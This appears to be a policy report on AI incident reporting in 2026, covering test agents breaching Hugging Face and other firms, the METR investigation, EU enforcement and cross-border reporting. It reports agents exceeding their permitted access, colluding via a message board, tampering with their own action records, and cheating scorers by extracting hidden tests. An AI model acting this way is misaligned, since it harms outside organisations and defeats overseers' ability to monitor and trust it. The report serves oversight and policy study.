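OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests for breaches. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet and found three incidents. CyberScoop reports that these involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) dates the earliest incidents to April, so they went undetected for nearly three months or longer. Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's disclosure.

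Google's case is the least documented. Fischer and Presta write that the company waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. This leaves unclear when Google first knew and whether it had told the three companies privately. Some delay before publication can be reasonable because a victim may need time to fix the vulnerability, but a newspaper's request for comment is a poor reason to end the delay.

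The Hugging Face disclosure did more to uncover other incidents than any legal duty. It led directly to Anthropic's review, and it also prompted OpenAI to recheck earlier training and test runs, where it found the Medicare breach. Neither company had been looking for such events systematically. This is some of the best evidence that sharing incident reports helps, since two companies learned from a description of one failure what to search for in records they already held.

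### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had three chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face's production systems. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were communicating through the message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weakness and told the supplier. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the breach of Hugging Face began.

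OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board at the time, and it concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) calls the monitoring inadequate. That criticism is fair for July, when OpenAI missed a break-in that lasted days, but in late June the monitoring worked and people misjudged what it had found.

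None of the three events had injured anyone or, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, damaged another organisation, so the current laws in California and the EU would very probably not have required a report. If they had, under New York's 72-hour deadline a report on the June alert would have been due on 30 June and one on the July discovery on 8 July, both before the breach. Under California's 15-day deadline, the June report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face, and the July report on 20 July, when OpenAI was telling Hugging Face about the breach.

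An early report would have prevented the breach only if somebody had read it and acted within days, and no US state agency is known to have staff who could do that. Still, to write the report, someone at OpenAI would have had to describe the message board to an outsider, which might have been enough to bring the matter to senior staff. This benefit depends more on how well a company escalates problems internally than on the regulator. OpenAI has since said it will set severity levels that trigger escalation and decide in advance who can halt a test.

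### The METR and Redwood investigation

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine how its agents had behaved. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. The result, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

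The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording everything one agent did in a run, including its written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. At first, OpenAI planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR described the gaps in this material, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a much broader set. METR estimates that the agents in the final set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

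The investigation changed the accepted account of the breach. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned. OpenAI had presented the breach as an attempt to steal the test's answers, and its own report still does, but METR found that the agents could already produce those answers within hours of starting to communicate. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation had used the board, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

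If agents only look for answers, a company can hide the answers better. It is harder to prevent agents from studying how their overseers check them, because better checks give them more to study.

In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that at least 20% of the agents in its data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed to do so in small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Whether the incident fell under California's category for deception could depend on this finding, but METR published it 37 days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the breach, and the state's 15-day deadline would have passed in early August.

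#### How independent was it?

METR took no fee, in line with its standard policy, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. METR could not keep the credits or spend them elsewhere, so they create a weaker conflict of interest than a fee of that size would. A regulator that wanted to repeat the six days of analysis without the company's help would need a similar budget.

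The credits also made the analysis dependent on OpenAI's models. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), too many for three people to read in the time available, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators write that these analysis agents made errors, were often biased in favor of the agent they were analyzing, and could have misled them without their noticing. METR caught one case in which an analysis agent failed to make clear that an attacking agent's action was plainly malicious, but it expects that other errors remain. A future inquiry could reduce the problem by using models from several developers, if the company under investigation allowed its transcripts to be sent outside the company.

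OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. For example, it limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100. As a safeguard, METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions unless the text noted it. Readers have to trust METR on this, but the statement gives an evaluator a way to protest publicly if a company cuts too much.

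METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, and its report includes much that is embarrassing for OpenAI. But an investigator that needs an invitation has a reason to soften its criticism, even if its staff are honest. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

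#### What was left out

OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material dated from 7 July or later. The parties agreed on seven questions, all about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed. The following were out of scope:

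- the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security compromise
- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems
- the earlier incidents in training, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July
- how the behaviour arose during training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern

The inquiry did not examine why staff let the test continue in June or why OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI has given the only public account of those decisions. An air accident investigation would have the same weakness if it examined the aircraft but not the airline's maintenance decisions.

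METR had published its own standard for such work the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the standard is that outside researchers should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR got most of the transcripts and the interviews. It could not study the training or run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away and said was unavailable to its own researchers too. METR had acknowledged that a full inquiry might take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Judged as a narrower inquiry, the August report was a good first stage, and there is a strong case for a second.

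GovAI describes the investigations of 2026 as voluntary and limited in scope, which left important questions unanswered. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. METR's report partly fills this gap. According to METR, the researchers told each agent to solve its task by one specific route and warned that any other would fail, which makes it hard to blame the breach on careless wording.

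The defence of the arrangement is that there would otherwise have been no outside inquiry, because no law required OpenAI to allow one. METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent", and it produced facts that contradicted the company's own account within a month. But Hugging Face had announced the breach before OpenAI knew about it, so OpenAI had little left to hide. METR's experience therefore does not show whether a developer would invite investigators after an incident that nobody else had noticed.

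### The EU's response

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach but filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. The AI Office still knew about that incident and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv. Independent security researchers made the incident public and said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' account.

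OpenAI also filed no report when its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion board. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. On the facts known so far, that interpretation is defensible for the German website but harder to judge for RubyGems, because people disagree about what happened there as well as what the law requires. Under the present rules, the company accused of an incident is the first to decide both what happened and what the law requires.

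In early September, the Commission warned developers to take incident reporting seriously. In mid-September, OpenAI described further cases of misbehaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for faster disclosure. The framework seems to be broader than the law, but OpenAI can change it at any time.

Accounts of the next step differ. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October, describes the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the EU's requests to October and reports that the Commission told Bloomberg in December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission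 is the best authority on its own procedure. By its account, the EU had requested information by the autumn but had not opened formal proceedings against either company.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. The Commission had asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they affected any EU-based organisations.

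Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This reading would avoid the Act's exemption for research, though legal experts have questioned whether the Act extends that far. The first big enforcement case would then be about poor risk assessment, and the Commission could win it without settling which incidents companies must report, so the confusion over RubyGems would remain.

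The pace is also a concern. More than four months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the report of possible proceedings. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August. But at that pace, the Commission will often examine models that developers have already replaced.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In its September brief, GovAI uses the Hugging Face breach to argue for changes to the EU and US state regimes. Most of the brief's seven recommendations correspond to a specific failure in 2026.

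1. Make near misses reportable. OpenAI's discoveries in June and early July would have been obvious candidates.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The breaches of Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and Anthropic's three victims all came from models in these settings.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI chose to invite METR and could have refused.
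4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. Hugging Face announced its breach without knowing whose agents were responsible, and the two companies made the connection by comparing credentials and server names.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve. Many of METR's transcripts had gaps, and they lacked times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct within the time and computing power available.
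6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and ensure that the whole industry hears the lessons. METR's inquiry did not cover OpenAI's repairs.

The fourth and fifth recommendations have had less attention than the others, but they may be the easiest to adopt. Companies would keep records and label their agents' traffic, neither of which requires judging how bad an event was. This would also help shorten the time before detection, which was the longest delay in most of these cases. If the agents' traffic had carried a readable label, Hugging Face could have telephoned OpenAI on the first day. But traffic may lose its label when an agent attacks through other people's computers, as these agents did.

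Near-miss reporting is harder, because the number of reports could be enormous. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of runs. Anthropic's rate of one breach in about 23,500 test runs would produce more than 42,000 events in just one billion. The real figure is probably much lower, because Anthropic was reviewing hacking tests in which internet access was possible, and most training runs are nothing like that. But the six runs behind Anthropic's rate involved actual break-ins, and near misses are normally more common than accidents. A regulator would need either a severity threshold, or summary statistics for minor events and individual reports for the rest. Otherwise important reports would get lost, as the Frontier Model Forum has warned.

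An independent investigation after every serious event would also strain the supply of investigators. The Hugging Face inquiry took three specialists six days on site, plus writing time, and answered only seven questions. The Decoder notes that METR had documented 44 earlier cases at the main AI companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. An organisation of METR's size could not have fully investigated them all. GovAI's third recommendation therefore depends heavily on the phrase "sufficiently serious", which legislators would have to define.

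### Does safe harbour buy candour or shield negligence?

The safe harbour is the most contested of GovAI's ideas. The case for it is that a candid report can become evidence against the company that files it. For example, OpenAI's admission that its staff saw a warning two weeks before the breach and let the test continue is useful to other developers, but also to a lawyer acting for Hugging Face. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to assist its outside lawyers in the response. American companies often run investigations through lawyers because legal privilege can help keep the findings out of court. OpenAI has not given this as its reason, but the arrangement shows how liability can influence an inquiry from the start.

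Software companies often hold "blameless" reviews, which look for faults in the system, so that their staff can speak candidly. When Anthropic disclosed its test breaches, it wrote that many factors had contributed and that its approach was "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture", as quoted by CyberScoop.

A blameless review makes sense among colleagues who all want to fix a system. The three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into never agreed to take part in the test, and they may reasonably want someone to accept blame. The same objection applies to a broad safe harbour. The fact that OpenAI's staff let the test go on is also the best evidence of negligence. If filing a report protected the company from any use of that fact, a careless developer could make itself safer in court by reporting promptly, leaving its victims worse off.

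A safe harbour could make companies more candid, but how much depends on the legal risk they face now. Fischer and Presta argue that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their AI agents break out and hack. The main US computer crime law requires proof that somebody intentionally gained access without authorisation, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. If the legal risk is this low, immunity would give companies little that they do not already have. However, negligence suits do not require intent, and nobody yet knows how courts will treat them in cases like these. Companies may be responding to that uncertainty more than to any established liability.

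The incidents of 2026 offer evidence for both sides of the debate over whether AI companies need a legal safe harbour to disclose incidents. Anthropic disclosed its test breaches without one, before any outsider had publicised them, so disclosure is possible without legal protection. OpenAI was open about the Hugging Face incident, but only after the victim had gone public. It then held the Medicare findings for at least 29 days and filed no EU report on RubyGems. Google commented only when a newspaper contacted it. Fear of liability could explain these delays and omissions, but so could embarrassment, commercial caution or an honest belief that the event was minor, which a safe harbour would not address.

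A narrower law would avoid the worst of the objection. It could stop a regulator or plaintiff from using the report itself as evidence, but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. It could also protect only companies that report quickly and take reasonable care, as China's rules on cybersecurity incidents already do for penalties. Going by the known dates, OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face would probably have been fast enough, but its notice to Australia would not. OpenAI would find it harder to show reasonable care in the Hugging Face case, because of the decision in June to let the test run.

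GovAI recommends only a pilot, which is sensible given how little evidence there is. A pilot could protect only reports of near misses, which by definition cause no reportable harm, so no victim would lose a claim. If companies then began to report events like OpenAI's June alert, legislators would have some reason to extend the protection to incidents that did cause harm. If companies still reported incidents only after a victim or a journalist had found out, liability was probably not the reason they had kept quiet.

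## How far do countries share AI incident reports with one another?

Governments share very few AI incident reports with one another. In the 2026 cases described above, the reports that crossed a border came from OpenAI, which emailed an Australian agency about the Medicare portal and notified the EU's AI Office about Hugging Face. No government is known to have passed a report to another in those cases. The EU comes closest to an exception, since a single report to the AI Office covers a market of 27 countries, but this arrangement doesn't extend to countries outside the EU.

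Four mechanisms could help fill the gap. The OECD has written a common report form and runs a questionnaire for AI companies on behalf of the G7. The United States and China have agreed to set up a line for AI incidents, and Singapore has proposed a voluntary pilot. The table compares all four with the five conditions for an operational regime. It also includes the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers press reports.

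| Mechanism | Agreed trigger | Recipient and deadline | Routine use on real cases | Exchange across a border | Consequence for non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD report form | A definition, but no duty to report | Neither | None required by the laws described above | Possible, if two authorities adopt it | None |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | A news story | Neither | Yes | Yes, since it is public | None |
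| G7 Hiroshima questionnaire | None | The OECD; no deadline tied to an incident | Only for accounts of risk management | Yes, since it is public | None |
| US-China channel, as announced in September 2026 | Undefined | Neither announced | No | Yes, between two countries | None announced |
| Singapore's pilot, as proposed in October 2026 | For participants to agree | For participants to agree | No | Yes, if it starts | None |

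All of them fail on consequences, but the gaps in the first two columns are more serious because even a voluntary exchange needs people who know what to send and where.

### The OECD's form and its press monitor

Perset and colleagues built the OECD's form from four existing tools: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal of product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Together these contained 88 possible items. The OECD kept ten that appeared in at least three of the tools and added 19 others it considered necessary, for a total of 29.

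None of the four tools was a system for passing investigation files between countries. The recall portal comes closest, with notices from 47 jurisdictions, but those notices are already public. This may explain the form's odd choice of compulsory items. Three of the seven are judgements about how the AI system was connected to the event, how severe the event was and what type of harm it did. Many of the facts that a second authority could check are optional, including the developer and the number of deaths or the money lost. Even the country is optional, although it was one of the ten items that most of the tools had in common.

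Keeping the compulsory part of the form short is defensible, because the OECD wants anyone to be able to file a report, and a member of the public may not know which company's model was involved. But a form that suits the public collects too little detail for two regulators who need to compare cases.

The OECD wrote the form for governments and encouraged national authorities to test it, but the European Commission and New York have each set their own rules for what reports contain. The form defines the data in a report but leaves others to decide who receives it and how. In 2025, the OECD planned to open its monitor to submissions in this format, which would test the form on real cases.

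Because the monitor relied on news stories at that time, its count measured press coverage as well as harm. Suppose 100 AI incidents happen every month and journalists cover 10 of them. If the Hugging Face breach makes editors more interested and they start covering 20, the monitor's count doubles even though harm has not changed. Anyone who uses the count to argue that AI is becoming more dangerous has to rule out an increase in coverage.

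Press reports also arrive late. In the Medicare case, a system that relies on news had nothing to find for about three months. The monitor's severity scale also deals mostly with physical harm, so it is of little use for rating a break-in that injures nobody.

A press monitor is a useful check on official reporting because it needs no cooperation from the company. OpenAI filed no formal EU report on the RubyGems incident, but outside researchers published their findings and journalists could write about them. If the press keeps finding serious cases that no authority has on file, either the reporting rules are too narrow or companies are ignoring them.

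### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative that began under Japan's presidency in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. At the G7's request, the OECD created a questionnaire in which organisations explain how they follow the code. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026), in *Inside AI risk management*, count 25 reports published in 2025. The OECD launched a revised version in late May 2026, and 31 reports followed between June and September.

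Growth may be slower than it looks. The OECD simplified the questionnaire and tried to attract smaller firms and companies that deploy AI built by others, so the increase may not mean that more frontier developers are taking part. Some organisations may also have reported in both years, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

One of the questionnaire's seven themes, governance and incident management, covers a company's procedures. This theme is probably why people sometimes mistake the questionnaire for an incident-reporting channel. The developer of the waterworks agent could complete it truthfully the day after the pumps stopped by describing how it handles emergencies, without mentioning the pumps. The OECD's next deadline, 15 January 2027, is only the cut-off for reports that will inform its next analysis.

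A foreign regulator can still make some use of the published answers. If a company has told the OECD that it promptly informs victims of an incident, the regulator can compare that statement with what the company did. The revised version makes such comparisons easier by combining tick-box answers with written descriptions.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In late September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced that they had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence". China's State Council published an almost identical sentence with "AI" in place of "SI", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's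 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments also announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

These differences are small, but they show that the two sides issued separate summaries rather than one agreed text. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The governments made a firmer commitment on military crisis communications during the same visit, agreeing to sign a memorandum of understanding, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026).

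US officials had announced their plans for an incident line before the leaders met. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating the line in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before. Some people have compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. The two announcements also did not specify which office would answer at either end or what a government should do when it receives an alert.

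Unlike a system for learning from failures, the channel is meant to defuse a crisis. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and got into a Chinese electricity company's network, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and might suspect the US government. US officials could quickly call to explain that the intruder was a runaway agent and how to shut it out.

The US government can make that call only if it knows what happened. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI took more than a week to realise that they were responsible, and it took much longer to find the Medicare breach. US federal guidance on reporting is voluntary, while the Chinese electricity company would probably have only an hour to report a sufficiently severe intrusion. The Chinese government could therefore know about the intrusion days or weeks before the US government could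 tell it anything. A domestic requirement to report incidents faster would improve the US end of the line more than better equipment would.

The other difficulty is trust. A government that had ordered an attack could use the line to blame a runaway agent. The other government would want evidence, such as the agent's logs, but neither announcement mentioned any right to ask for it.

IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) linked the next exchange to the two presidents' expected meeting in Shenzhen, where China was due to host the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in November. For the channel promised in September to work, the two sides needed to agree at least on which incidents qualify, who answers the call and how soon after an incident it must be made.

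### Singapore's proposed pilot

Singapore's proposal is closer to what the OECD had in mind. It grew out of a September 2026 appeal led by Norway and Finland. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks governments for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", among other things. The published list has leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany and Kenya, as well as the president of the European Commission. The United States and China are not on the list.

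On 28 October, Norway and Finland held a virtual meeting with 22 countries and the Commission. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, used the meeting to suggest an international pilot for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). The participating countries would first agree on incident categories and what information to share. They would then look for a secure way to collect and exchange reports, find out what works, and only afterwards consider a wider system. Wong suggested that small groups of interested countries from different regions lead such work.

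Wong's proposed pilot for sharing AI incident reports across borders would draw on reports from users. Wong argued that current knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures and near misses. Existing reporting duties don't cover many of these incidents. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that participation would be voluntary and that any exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial concerns.

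The events of 2026 partly support Wong's argument. Hugging Face noticed its intruders before OpenAI did, but Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI. Users can report what went wrong on their own systems, but they will miss some intrusions and seldom know why a model behaved as it did.

Wei and Heim identify seven choices in the design of any AI incident reporting system. Wong's proposal settles three of them. The goal is learning, the system includes events that caused no harm, and participation is voluntary. The proposal partly settles a fourth, saying that users would submit reports but not who would receive them. It leaves the participants to agree on the types of incident. The last two choices, whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report, also remain open. Anonymity could be difficult if the pilot adopted the OECD's form, which requires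 information about the reporter.

Finland and Norway replied only in general terms. According to EconoTimes, they promised in a joint statement that experts from interested countries would discuss ways to improve AI safety and security. They gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, later said that the UN's special summit on AI safety, held in Barbados on 23 November, had responded to the September appeal. But according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, the main message the ministry took from the summit was about human-centred AI and sharing its benefits more fairly. The Paris Call, published in Ottawa as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), also includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents.

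Even so, this is the most promising of the four mechanisms for learning from failures, because two or three willing countries could start it without a treaty. Its main weakness is that the United States is not taking part. In the waterworks example, Kenya and Ireland were both on the September list, so their regulators might well exchange reports, but the people who know how the model learned to search for passwords would be in a country outside the group.

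### How would two regulators know that they hold reports of one event?

Suppose Kenya and Ireland both adopt the OECD's form. After the town loses its water, the waterworks reports to a Kenyan authority. The contractor, which runs the agent from a data centre in Ireland, does not know that any pumps stopped. It finds an odd login in its records and reports that to an Irish authority. The waterworks and the contractor each fill in only the seven compulsory items.

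| Compulsory item | Waterworks' report in Kenya | Contractor's report in Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Town without water after pump failure | Agent used a stored password outside its task |
| Description | Two pumps stopped overnight; AI billing software may be involved | Billing agent logged in to a client's control system |
| AI system's connection to the event | Contributing factor | Direct cause |
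| Person reporting | Affected organisation | Company that deployed the agent |
| Supporting material | Pump records | Log of the agent's actions |
| Severity | Serious incident | Hazard |
| Type of harm | Critical infrastructure | Economic |

Both reports are honest and meet the form's requirements. An official who read both might guess that they are related, but none of their entries match, and a program comparing the categories would treat them as unrelated. An international count would include one serious incident and one hazard. The Kenyan authority would not learn about the password, nor the Irish authority about the dry taps.

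The optional date could even make matters worse. If the agent stopped the pumps at 12:30 a.m. on 12 March in Kenya, it was 9:30 p.m. on 11 March in Ireland.

A shared form for regulators would need at least the following:

- the time the event began, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and the time somebody noticed it
- the names of the affected organisation and of the system that the agent reached
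- the model and its version, the developer, and the company that deployed it
- a technical trace that both sides can find in their own logs, such as a network address
- a case number and a contact person, so that later reports can refer to the same file

The OECD's form has optional items for the date, the model and the companies behind it. Reporters identify affected parties only by category, such as "business" or "government", and the form has no item for a shared case number. A technical trace would appear only if the reporter attached one.

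The trace is the most valuable addition. A popular agent may cause several incidents on the same day, so a match on model and date is weak evidence that two reports describe the same incident. Two logs that show a connection between the same pair of machines in the same minute are much stronger evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face found their match in a similar way.

Regulators could check whether their reports match before they disclose anything else. Many computer systems give each login session a long random identifier, which may appear in both the agent's log and the pump controller's log. Each regulator could put the identifier through a hash function, which turns data into a short code that is impractical to reverse, and the two could then compare codes. If the codes are equal, the reports almost certainly concern the same session, and the regulators can negotiate over what else to share.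 Neither regulator has revealed much if the codes differ.

### Why authorities hold reports back

A good form solves the problem only when both authorities have a report to compare, and differing definitions often prevent that. GovAI gives the clearest example, the Hugging Face breach. The EU received a notice, but California did not require one. Geography causes similar gaps. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will direct a report to the member state where the incident happened, so that rule provides no recipient for a report of an incident in Kenya.

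Countries are unlikely to agree soon on one threshold, since each has written its own into law. They could more easily agree to exchange facts and let the recipient classify the incident. Officials in Nairobi and Dublin may define "serious incident" differently, but they would both understand a report that two pumps stopped for 24 hours and nobody was injured. The OECD's form instead makes severity compulsory and the measurable harm optional.

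Trade secrets are harder to deal with. An agent's full log can reveal how a company instructs its models, what tools it gives them and how it tests them. OpenAI kept the right to remove non-public information even from METR's report, which it had invited. A company will be more nervous about a foreign authority that may have different confidentiality rules or close ties to a competitor. The OECD says sharing should not override laws on privacy, intellectual property or security, so its form gives an authority no new legal power to send confidential material abroad. Two countries would need a separate agreement for that, and a company's lawyers would want to see it before the company wrote a candid report.

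Government secrecy rules can stop an authority from sharing a report even when it wants to. Services Australia passed the Medicare report to the country's signals intelligence agency, and the US guidance on control incidents comes partly from the NSA. Intelligence agencies are a sensible choice for investigating intrusions, but their analysis may depend on secret sources. Once that analysis is added to a file, officials may be able to share the file only with close allies. Writing a short unclassified account on the first day, before any secret material is added, would partly solve this problem.

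The last barrier is that someone could use a good incident report to cause another incident. This would be a problem even between governments that trusted each other completely. The OECD's form has an optional item for the steps needed to reproduce an event. Investigators need those steps, but a criminal could use them to stop another town's pumps. The danger grows with the number of recipients. If each of the 23 participants in the October meeting had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 21%.

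People who find a flaw in ordinary software usually withhold the details until the supplier has fixed it. This would work for the waterworks, which can change its password in minutes. It works less well when the weakness is in the AI model itself, because the developer may need to retrain the model, and nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model already downloaded. In those cases, authorities could tell one another how to recognise the behaviour and how to limit what an agent can reach, but share the method of producing the behaviour only with the few people who need it.

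## How does a third-party capability evaluation work, and what can it show?

One genuine success in an outside evaluation is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, such as take over a company's network without human help. It is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability, because a failure may only mean that the evaluator gave it poor tools or too few attempts.

### From a threat to a set of tasks

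An evaluator starts by working out who might use the model to do harm, and how. Suppose a criminal already has access to part of a company's network and wants an AI agent to take over the rest of it. The evaluator lists the skills this attack needs and writes tasks to test them, preferably tasks that a program can score.

To evaluate cyber capabilities, UK AISI uses both short exercises and simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. In one comparison, it gave models 70 exercises, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest exercises would suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest typically need deep expertise. A range tests whether a model can combine such skills. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

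The design of the tasks limits what a failure can show. UK AISI built another range, Cooling Tower, around attacks on the systems that control industrial equipment. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not finish it in April 2026. But UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial controls. The agent at the waterworks already had the password for the pumps, so a failure like this would not have shown that the town was safe.

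### What access does the evaluator get?

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* sorts access to a model into four depths.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product only | Use the model as customers do, after release | No burden on the developer | Safeguards can hide abilities, and usage limits restrict the number of attempts |
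| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers before release, sometimes with the model's reasoning or without its safeguards | Can find a danger before the public gets the model | Results depend heavily on the choice of prompts |
| Grey-box | See some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next token, and retrain the model on chosen examples | More accurate estimates, and a better chance of bringing out hidden abilities | The data can reveal the model's size and design |
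| White-box | Inspect and change the model's internal states | Can uncover abilities that prompting misses entirely | The greatest risk of leaking secrets, possibly even the weights |

Evaluators with black-box access can measure a model's abilities much more accurately if they can test a version without safeguards. If a filter blocks a request to write an attack program, a model that could have written it scores zero, yet anyone who later gets around the filter can use that ability. Access to the model's written reasoning also helps, because evaluators can use it to tell whether the model tried and failed or refused. METR (2026) received both kinds of access for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

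Evaluators also want information, such as the contents of the training data and the results of the developer's own tests. They can get the deepest access to an open-weight model without asking, but they may still know little about how the developer trained it.

### Elicitation, scoring and comparison

In the next step, elicitation, the evaluator's limit on how long the agent may work can by itself change the result. UK AISI let Claude Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges. The model was still making progress as it approached that limit, and UK AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

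Scoring can't be purely mechanical because models don't always solve the tasks as intended. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated. On one task, METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol hide code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and on another it saw the model extract source code that detailed the expected answer.

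How an evaluator scores cheating can largely determine the result. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to eWeek's July 2026 report, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The higher estimate is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. Evaluators can best address this problem by searching the transcripts for cheating and publishing the result under each scoring rule, as METR did.

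METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its usual agent software. About two weeks after METR published this, agents running that model and another model broke into Hugging Face to learn how to fool a scorer. The cheating rate was a better warning of that breach than the time horizon was.

Finally, evaluators need something to compare a score with. UK AISI grades its exercises by the human skill they require and also compares models with earlier ones. It found, for example, that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on these exercises as the best cyber models released four months earlier. Officials can use such a lag to estimate when an ability now confined to a few companies will be available to anyone.

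### UK AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

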